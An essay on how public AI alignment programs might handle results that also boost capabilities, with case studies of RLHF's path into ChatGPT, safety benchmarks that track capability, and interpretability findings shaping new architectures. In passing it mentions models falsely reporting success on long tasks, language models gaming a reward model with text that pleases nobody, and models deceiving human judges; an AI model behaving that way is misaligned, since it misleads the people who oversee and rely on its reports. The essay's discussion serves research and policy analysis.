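# Publication, secrecy and capability spillover in public AI alignment programs

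## The publication problem in a public alignment program

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Some governments now fund this research through public alignment programs, which either give grants or run institutes with their own technical staff. Each program has to decide what to do with its results. Usually the researchers publish and nobody objects, but the decision is harder when the same result makes AI systems both safer and more powerful.

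Suppose a publicly funded team finds a new way to train language models. While a model works through a long job, such as rewriting a large program, the method rewards it for reporting truthfully at every step what it has finished and what has gone wrong. Models trained this way stop falsely reporting success. They also catch their own mistakes sooner, so they can finish jobs of several days that they couldn't finish before. The team has a paper ready and must decide whether to publish it.

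Although the team is imaginary, the combination is plausible. *Tev* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for long tasks, describes the ability to work alone for hours or days as economically valuable and as essential to AI systems that improve themselves. Training for long tasks is difficult partly because a model gets very little feedback along the way. The researchers addressed this by rewarding the model at each step using a measure of progress, which let them train models on tasks that had been intractable. A model that reports truthfully on its own progress might provide much the same signal.

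### What counts as spillover

Capability is what an AI system can do. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses "general capabilities" to cover abilities such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and skill at making a series of decisions. It compares a model A with two attempts to improve on it. Model B does better on a safety measure with no gain in general capabilities, while model C does better on both. The paper calls model C's extra ability a "capabilities externality".

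Capability spillover is the part of a safety result that also makes AI systems more capable, or cheaper to make capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes spillover in one version of its mathematical model of how to divide computing power. In that version, extra computing for safety research also speeds up capability, with the strength of the effect set at 0.2.

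Truthfulness is one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples. A more truthful model may be more accurate (right more often), better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest (it asserts only what it holds to be true). Greater accuracy is also greater capability, so they advise safety researchers to aim at calibration and honesty. Planning further ahead also has mixed effects, since it can let a system reach harder goals but may also make it act more prudently and avoid steps it cannot take back. They advise measuring every method twice, once on its safety goal and once on ordinary tests of capability. The imaginary team could do that in a few weeks and learn that it has a model C, but it would still have to decide what to do with the paper.

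Safety benchmarks can also mislead. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that some correlate so closely with general capability that their scores are likely to rise anyway as models get stronger. It adds that grant applicants have a reason to describe their work as safety research even if it mostly advances capability. A public alignment program makes grants, so it should expect some applicants to do this.

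There is a deeper trouble with the word "alignment" itself. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideals behind it:

- Under "task reliability", an AI system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and any shortfall in competence is a shortfall in alignment.
- Under "social judiciousness", a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful trends in society.
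- Under "takeover avoidance", the worry is a very capable system that works toward ends its makers would reject.

Someone who holds the task-reliability view would say that the imaginary method has no spillover, because getting better at long tasks is alignment. Someone worried about takeover might count the same improvement against the method. Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence. Many researchers see reducing them as progress, but those who fear takeover may object unless specific countermeasures come with it, because it makes the systems more competent.

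The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines alignment as developing systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours", and it wants them to stay under human oversight. That definition could fit either view, but the two questions in AISI's *Our priority research areas* are closer to the takeover view: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. For a funder with those questions, capability is a quantity separate from safety, so it makes sense to ask how much capability a safety result gives away.

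### Information hazards, misuse and theft

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Spillover is an information hazard if faster progress in AI is dangerous, or if it is dangerous in certain hands, but people who doubt both will see spillover only as a benefit.

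Bostrom's subtypes, listed on a forum page on *types of information hazards*, help determine what a program can usefully withhold. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea that creates risk even without the details. For the imaginary team, the data are the training code and settings. The idea, that rewarding truthful progress reports makes models last longer on hard jobs, can be stated in one sentence. An attention hazard arises when merely pointing to a potent idea raises the risk, so a government that conspicuously withholds a paper may add to the risk by drawing attention to its idea.

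Misuse is a different problem from capability spillover, although people often discuss the two together. A result can help someone with bad aims without making any model more capable. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they give people, including irresponsible ones, fine-grained control over what an AI system does. It calls for a short assessment of such risks in every technical alignment paper. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a related concern about deliberate misuse of alignment methods, though it rejects a halt to the research. A censor who makes a chatbot avoid a topic benefits from the model's obedience. This would be spillover only if the model also became more capable, for example if a company's chatbot could now work through a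 weekend.

Code, notes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be stolen even if they are never published. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. The remedy for theft is security, which also matters to publication decisions because withholding a result does little good if it can easily be stolen.

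### Three claims on the same result

Taxpayers have the clearest claim on the imaginary method, because they paid for it. Governments sometimes act on this principle. The first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) belongs to the British Crown, which released it under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse the text. But this was an easy case, because the update is a synthesis of existing research and contains no new training method.

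Other developers also have a claim, because they need the method to make their own systems safer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to prepare, describes much safety research as an "area of mutual interest". It compares this to aviation safety, on which Boeing and Airbus cooperate even though they compete for sales, because an accident anywhere hurts everyone. But it excludes sensitive intellectual property and limits the point to safety advances that offer minimal competitive edge, and the imaginary method offers a large one.

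The third claim belongs to whoever would lose if rivals, whether companies or states, moved faster. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish two effects of safety research. It may advance the global frontier, meaning the best that any AI system can do, or it may help a rival catch up with the leader even if the frontier doesn't move. They name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, as a safety technique that also improves performance. Other safety work carries little of this risk. For instance, a method for checking how much computing power a training run used probably doesn't advance the frontier.

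*Tev* illustrates how open-source models might catch up with commercial ones. It says that open-source models lag on long tasks largely because they lack training data and a working recipe. With the paper's recipe, a model of 27 billion parameters matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, two leading commercial models, on one benchmark when each had five attempts per task. The result is narrow because the training data came from the same family of tasks as the benchmark, but it is still a large gain from a method that can be described in one paper.

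The dilemma is hard to resolve because the developers' claim and the danger from rivals rest on the same property. Safety techniques often reduce a model's abilities, and researchers call this loss a safety tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) observes that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when the tax is low, both in lost capability and in difficulty of implementation. The imaginary method has a negative tax because it helps with long tasks. Companies that care nothing for honesty would adopt it for that benefit and get the honesty as well. If the part that helps with long tasks could be removed, many of them would lose their reason to adopt the method.

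### Between full publication and secrecy

The team has more options than publishing or withholding a result. A program that wants a say in the decision can require pre-publication review, in which someone other than the authors checks a finished result for potential harm before its release. The review could lead to any of the following outcomes, or a mixture of them.

- Full publication puts everything in the open: the paper, the training code, the data and perhaps a trained model.
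- Delay means that the team publishes the same material later, on a fixed date or after some event, such as the adoption of the method by the main developers.
- In a partial release, the team publishes some of the material and keeps the rest.
- Sharing with named parties gives the whole result to a short list of recipients, such as certain companies or the safety institutes of allied states, on condition that they keep it to themselves.
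- Classification is a legal decision by a government that the information is secret. Only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may then see it.

AI researchers already commonly release only part of their work, and they decide for themselves what to withhold. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a method that uses a deliberately unsafe component to produce safe answers, but withholds that component's weights to guard against misuse. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports that all ideas about AI capabilities were intentionally removed from the paper, which is a precaution against spillover. This was possible because the paper is about a way of testing models, which can be explained without advice on building a stronger model.

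The forum post *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes making this separation general. Alignment methods would be open to all, including training code and procedures in public repositories, while capabilities would remain under control. This is workable for much alignment research, but it fails for the imaginary method, because the same training code makes the model both honest and good at long tasks. Publishing the idea but withholding the code would delay others only until a competent group rebuilt it, which may not take long if the idea is simple.

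### The programs that exist, and a much larger one

AISI's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, is an international fund for alignment research. In its first round it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Applications are closed, and AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. The fund's backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, but also OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, several of which would profit from capability spillover. The fund also offers researchers access to venture capital for commercial alignment products.

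The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Until the fall of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an abbreviation that Canada's AI Safety Institute also uses. The center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, does research with industry and leads unclassified evaluations of what AI models can do in areas such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. It has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), but NIST still issues the center's draft guidance for public comment.

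Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, proposed a much larger program in FAI's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The US government would build AI models well beyond what companies could then afford, to learn how such models behave years before they reach the market. His budget was "several billion dollars", on the order of a hundred times the first round of the Alignment Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* quotes a 2024 call by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a similar program, but with the stated purpose of racing to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people.

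Hammond gave the project five functions. It would bring together the heads of the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. It would speed up the construction of government data centers with no connection to outside networks. It would compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities. It would give academic researchers testbeds for studying the insides of large models, a field known as interpretability. Finally, it would provide a computing platform for the government's own AI models.

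Disclosure rules would follow three tiers, like the safety levels of biology laboratories. The green tier covers low-risk work, including nearly all commercial products, which companies would continue without interference. The orange tier covers models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, the strongest public model at the time. Their developers would disclose their plans to the government confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights closed. The red tier covers the largest training runs, which could take place only inside the secured government centers, some of them top secret.

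Hammond suggests using the computing power in a training run as a rough test for the upper tiers, and notes that the threshold might have to drop if someone discovers a more efficient way to train. An alignment result with enough capability spillover could be such a discovery, and publishing it in full would let companies reach Orange or Red abilities with less computing power than the rules assume. The proposal keeps plans, weights and some sites secret and opens other sites to outside scientists, but Hammond does not say whether a safety finding from a Red facility could be shared outside it.

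## How RLHF moved from alignment research into products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of capability spillover. Alignment researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version of it in 2017 as a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Five years later, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. People who worry about AI risk still disagree about whether the work did more good than harm.

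### How RLHF works

A newly trained language model predicts the next word of a web page, which is not the same as answering a question well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used RLHF to turn one such model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired 40 contractors, known as labelers, and worked in three steps:

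1. Labelers wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The model produced several answers to the same prompt, and labelers ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

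The second step needs a number that shows how badly the reward model predicted a labeler's choice, so that training can reduce it. For a pair of answers, this number (the loss) is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person will prefer the first answer.

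If a user asks how long to boil an egg, the reward model might give 1.2 to a short answer and 0.4 to a rambling one. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the labeler will choose the short answer. If she does, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If she chooses the rambling one, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. Training then adjusts the two scores to reduce the loss. The gradient on the scores is more than twice as large in the second case because the prediction was worse.

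The third step has a built-in danger. The reward model is only an estimate of what people like, and a language model that pursues high scores without limit may find strange text that scores well and pleases nobody. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, meaning the one that came out of the first step:

reward − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability)

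The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.1, an answer that the new model gives 20 times as often as the original did has a penalty of 0.3, which reduces a score of 2.0 to 1.7. An answer that the new model gives 10,000 times as often has a penalty of 0.92, which reduces a score of 2.4 to 1.48. Training therefore favors the first answer, even though its score before the penalty was lower.

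### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied RLHF to Atari games and simulated robots, not language. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which typically took three to five seconds. The reward model learned from these choices, and at the same time the game-playing program or robot learned from the reward model. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in a formula, with about an hour of human time.

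OpenAI and DeepMind both presented their work on learning from human feedback as safety research. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) justified the work on the grounds that a slightly wrong goal function can lead to dangerous behavior. In DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (2017), Leike, Martic and Legg argued that safety research has to be open and collaborative for good practices to spread widely. Neither announcement described publication as a risk.

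OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In its 2020 project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people compared summaries instead of video clips, and the company hired a small group of contractors rather than anonymous crowd workers to get better data. InstructGPT followed in March 2022 and used a wide range of prompts, many from OpenAI's customers.

In InstructGPT's best-known result, labelers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only what is in the given text. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3, but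 it was no less biased.

RLHF did not clearly make the model more capable. It lowered the model's scores on several public tests of reading and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of the original training back in to limit the loss. A reviewer who measured both alignment and general capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika advise, would have recorded a large gain on the alignment goal and a small loss on ordinary tests. The spillover was in usefulness and cost, because users now preferred a small model's answers to those of a model a hundred times its size.

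ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data.

By 2026, RLHF is one of several post-training methods. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, date the three-step recipe to 2022 and 2023. In 2024 the makers of open models such as Llama 3 moved to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They also added verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and receives a reward of 1 for answering 77. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this kind of training central to its R1 model in 2025. Some developers now train many specialist models and merge them into one.

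Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes a newer approach for tasks with no checkable answer, in which a language model grades each answer against written criteria. Verifiable rewards use the same training algorithms as RLHF, but counting all their gains as spillover from RLHF would overstate its influence. Those algorithms are general tools, and checking arithmetic with a program does not require human preferences.

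### The dispute over its net effect

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, defended the work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thinks a field has to build the simple solution before it can make progress on the hard problems, partly because warnings about how that solution will fail persuade few people until it exists. Some proposals for supervising AI systems that outperform people also use the same components as RLHF. In one of these, debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

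He thinks the harm was small. In his view, when he wrote, a model that imitated good answers was almost as useful commercially as one trained with RLHF, and companies would have adopted RLHF on their own once it became profitable. He also doubts that holding it back would have made AI much safer, because he thinks AI systems would have looked weaker than they were and progress would have sped up abruptly once people noticed.

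Christiano's main critic in the comments found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier. The critic saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and put ChatGPT's effect at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more weight to other factors. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users as an assistant and had made it much easier to try, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that a model trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

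The evidence on that last point is mixed. Commenters compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained on highly rated answers without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003, which had full RLHF. Christiano judged the difference real but modest. Another commenter had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better, but others pointed out that the underlying models might also have differed. The critic later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which had reportedly gone without RLHF, and was told that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. InstructGPT offers a cleaner comparison, which supports the critic somewhat. Labelers preferred it about 73% of the time to a version trained only by imitation, which shows a consistent difference but not necessarily a big one.

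The two sides were closer on money than they sounded. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would add 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and guessed that the extra money might bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks. He guessed one to four weeks for the release of ChatGPT as a whole. The critic guessed eight to sixteen, arguing that this money was aimed at AGI more directly than most AI spending. These are personal estimates based on little data, and they concern a product launch. Publishing the 2017 paper can account for only part of that launch's effect.

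### Would others have found it, and did alignment need it?

A third commenter argued that the alignment researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm, because they would not have. Christiano replied that most science matters because it makes things happen sooner or in a different form, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but his defense then depends on how much sooner RLHF arrived and what alignment researchers did with the extra years.

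The idea of learning from human feedback was certainly already available. Christiano and colleagues cite more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, and experiments with real human feedback from as early as 2009. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as one from 2012. Their formula for predicting choices dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo system for rating chess players. They claim scale as their new contribution, since they made the approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. Over the next three years, other researchers used human feedback for translation, dialogue and story writing.

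Without alignment researchers, a working RLHF recipe for large language models might plausibly have arrived a year or two later, though no evidence settles this. The critic observed that by the time of ChatGPT, the only capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano answered that the ChatGPT team under John Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and would have built RLHF or something as good. The critic was not persuaded, because Schulman also had safety motives. Other groups found a partial substitute in training models on large collections of public tasks with written instructions. But when OpenAI trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, labelers preferred the results to those of its imitation-only model less than 30% of the time. Somebody would probably have closed that gap once language models were worth selling.

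Whether alignment researchers needed to develop RLHF themselves also depends partly on timing. Debate and similar methods build on RLHF, and it is hard to study how a model deceives its human judges until someone has trained a model on human judgments. But a commenter on another of Christiano's posts suggested that safety researchers leave RLHF to the companies, which needed it for their products anyway, and work on the problems it would not solve. The most compelling objection Christiano knows is a related one, that alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF because most of the follow-up work did not succeed on models of GPT-3's size and seems to have begun working only later. He had expected the more advanced methods to become interesting on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

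The benefit of having RLHF early was smaller than its inventors had hoped. The harm was probably small too, if Christiano's estimate of a few weeks is anywhere near right. Both depend on how soon rivals would have developed the method anyway, which is unknown. If they were about to, publishing it did little harm, but an alignment program also had less reason to fund it.

### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

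Much of this argument relied on anecdotes and guesses. *Safetywashing* measured how safety and capability are related on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. It scored 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and medical exam questions, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of these scores on which the models differ most. That mix accounts for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and a model's value on it is its capabilities score.

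*Safetywashing* then computes the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the score and the benchmark rank the models in the same order, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. The paper treats any correlation below 40% as low.

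| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people like the answers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Whether people like the answers | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Questions for research on supervising strong AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Bias in ambiguous situations | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
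| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

In *Safetywashing*, around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The top two rows matter most for RLHF because they measure how well a model pleases people, which is what RLHF trains for. Small choices of metric can also change the result. One measure of calibration correlates with accuracy at 95.5% and another at only 20.1%, because the first rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The paper does not cover interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

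In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by the same researchers, one reader argued that the correlations describe the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable and have had more safety training, so the two rise together even if neither causes the other. The reader added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with a lot of safety training. The researchers agreed that the figures show no causal link and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which problems will remain as models improve. They said the method makes most sense among models trained in similar ways.

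Two papers from 2026 support part of the finding and complicate the rest. *One Capability or Many?* found that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in capability scores, but the data fit several abilities that improve together over time just as well as one general ability, which gives some support to the objection about history. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlate more strongly with capability tests than with one another, though the correlation with capability is negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, or refuses harmless ones, measure something separate.

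Small samples are another weakness. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a test in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across the first nine models, the ability to recognize harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on a general knowledge test, but the correlation fell to 0.16 with 20 models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), using 134 models, found three distinct abilities behind eight safety benchmarks, so safety is not a single quantity that can be compared with capability.

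For a public funder, the larger problem is that these studies show only whether a safety score tends to rise as models become more capable. The funder wants to know whether a particular safety result will make models more capable if others adopt it, and a correlation across existing models cannot show that. The correlation can still help identify a grant applicant whose safety benchmark would improve with any bigger model. A negative correlation doesn't rule out spillover either, since a method that fixes sycophancy might also make a better product. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that safety is a judgment about potential harm, so GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it can help design a weapon.

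### What a public funder could have known in 2017

If a government program had paid for the 2017 paper and had to decide whether to release it, an ordinary capability test would have given no reason for concern. Systems trained on human feedback were meant to do nearly as well as systems with access to the game's true score, and they did better on only some tasks.

A careful reader could have seen that RLHF had wide uses. Christiano and colleagues wrote in their introduction that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly where the goal was already well specified, and that overcoming this limit would greatly expand its possible impact. This is a fair description of the later spillover, but it includes no hint of chatbots or of when the spillover would happen. Even the inventors could not have predicted the timing, since by Christiano's account a trial on the language models of mid-2017 did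 not look promising enough to pursue at larger scale.

The idea behind RLHF was already in the literature, so the program could have withheld only the code and the practical details, such as averaging several reward models and assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. To prevent ChatGPT, it would have had to keep those details secret for five years and hope that nobody else worked them out while language models became valuable. Academic alignment researchers would also have gone without them during that time.

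Secrecy would also not have kept the method from the companies that mattered, because the 2017 paper was written by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. The method's commercial value was much easier to see in March 2022, when OpenAI published how it had trained InstructGPT, including the size of its datasets and a way to limit the drop in scores on standard benchmarks. By then OpenAI was training the models on its customers' prompts, and a public funder would have had no say in whether it published.

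## Whether interpretability research has advanced capabilities

RLHF was a complete training method that a company could adopt, but interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, mostly produces explanations. For an explanation to make AI more capable, someone has to build something with it. In the best-known suspected case, a finding about how language models copy text influenced the design of new architectures, and some large open models now include layers descended from one of them.

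### Induction heads

Most language models are Transformers, which use a component called attention to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from earlier ones. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) studied heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

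Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word as one token. An induction head works with another head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head adds to each word a record of the word before it. The position of "sat" now holds the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head finds the position whose record matches "cat". This is the position of "sat".
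3. The induction head raises the probability that the next word is "sat".

Once the model has written "sat", the same steps give "on", and the model can continue until it has repeated the whole sentence. The steps work for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated random sequences.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggested that induction heads might explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. This ability lets a user teach a model a task by putting a few examples in the prompt. Among the 34 models studied, those with more than one layer formed induction heads early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. Changing the architecture to shift when the heads formed also shifted when the improvement occurred, and removing the heads from small models greatly reduced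 in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

A later experiment supports the causal claim for somewhat larger models, at least on artificial sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters still did better than chance, but much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

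Olsson and colleagues presented their work as safety research and did not propose a way to build a better model. They hoped that reverse engineering models would help researchers fix current safety problems and anticipate future ones. They noted that in-context learning makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after a long text.

### What H3 and Hyena took from the finding

Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts because it compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons, and one of 2,000 needs about two million. State space models avoid this by carrying a fixed-size summary from one token to the next, so the computation they need grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. In 2022 they did well on audio but clearly worse than Transformers on language.

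Nine months after the Anthropic paper, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) looked for the reason with two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a model has to recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the recall task, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". The paper cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning.

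Existing state space models did badly on both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across a sequence, and designed a new layer, H3, to do both. In the recall example, an H3 layer can handle the key "a" as follows:

1. One component keeps the most recent tokens. When "2" arrives, this component shows that the token before it was "a".
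2. A multiplication acts as a gate. It lets "2" through because "a" came before it, and blocks the other numbers.
3. A second component stores "2" for the rest of the sequence.
4. When "a" appears again, another multiplication releases the stored "2".

The first component does much the same job as the earlier head in the cat example. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* also quotes a passage in which the H3 team credits the Anthropic paper for a sketch of how two attention layers can solve the recall task. But Fu and colleagues credit the recall task itself to a 2016 paper, and they based the H3 layer's structure loosely on linear attention, a variant of attention that takes less compute.

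In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) relied more heavily on such tasks. They made the recall task harder, with more symbols and much longer sequences, and used the results to choose between versions of their design. Hyena replaces attention with multiplications like those in H3 and long convolutions, which are weighted sums over the earlier text. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena recalled the right answer 97.2% of the time and H3 0.6%. According to the case study, the Hyena team said their work "would not have been possible" without interpretability research, among other things.

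At 355 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's quality on ordinary text using about 20% less training computation. The smallest version saved almost no computation. Hyena ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimized form of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but it was slower on texts shorter than roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

### How much the finding mattered

Fu and colleagues published enough results for a rough estimate. The table compares H3 with two older state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, and with a Transformer. Guessing would score 5% on the induction task and 25% on the recall task. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. The last column shows the perplexity of models that keep two ordinary attention layers.

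| Model | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 on its own nearly matched the Transformer, which suggests that the tasks had exposed a real weakness. But the tasks were an imperfect guide to text prediction, because Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both and still predicted text better.

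The last column makes the finding look less important. Gated State Spaces had barely beaten chance on the induction task, but it also beat the Transformer once two attention layers were added. H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. The attention layers probably supplied most of the recall that H3 was designed to provide. This matters because the large models that now use state space layers also keep some attention.

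Induction heads also contributed little to the paper's speed gains. A hybrid H3 model generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer of similar size, but this came from the fixed-size summary, which older state space models also had. Training became faster because a new algorithm made better use of the hardware.

### What became of the architectures

Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the Transformer. *Zoology* (2023) compared 17 language models and found that the best designs built from convolutions and multiplications still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. Poor recall explained 82% of the gap. On a recall test, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat one of these designs with 1.4 billion.

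Hyena's successors have done best outside language. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes StripedHyena 2, which trains 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than an optimized Transformer at 40 billion parameters. StripedHyena 2 is the basis of Evo 2, a DNA model published in *Nature* as *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). For language, Ku and colleagues write that hybrids built on state space models or linear attention have struggled to displace the Transformer.

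H3 led to a more successful model, Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), which simplified H3's design and made the layer's settings depend on the current token, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. Gu and Dao name induction as one of two tasks that motivated this change. The 3-billion-parameter version of Mamba matched Transformers twice its size. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) treats H3 as the last and most successful attempt to do without input-dependent settings, which then replaced H3's fixed construction.

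Nvidia's open models now use Mamba's successor, Mamba-2. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), they have many Mamba-2 layers and only a few attention layers, because Mamba-2 needs a constant amount of memory while generating text. The version in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) keeps the hybrid design. *SpectralShift* (2026) reports that other recent models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, use forms of linear attention.

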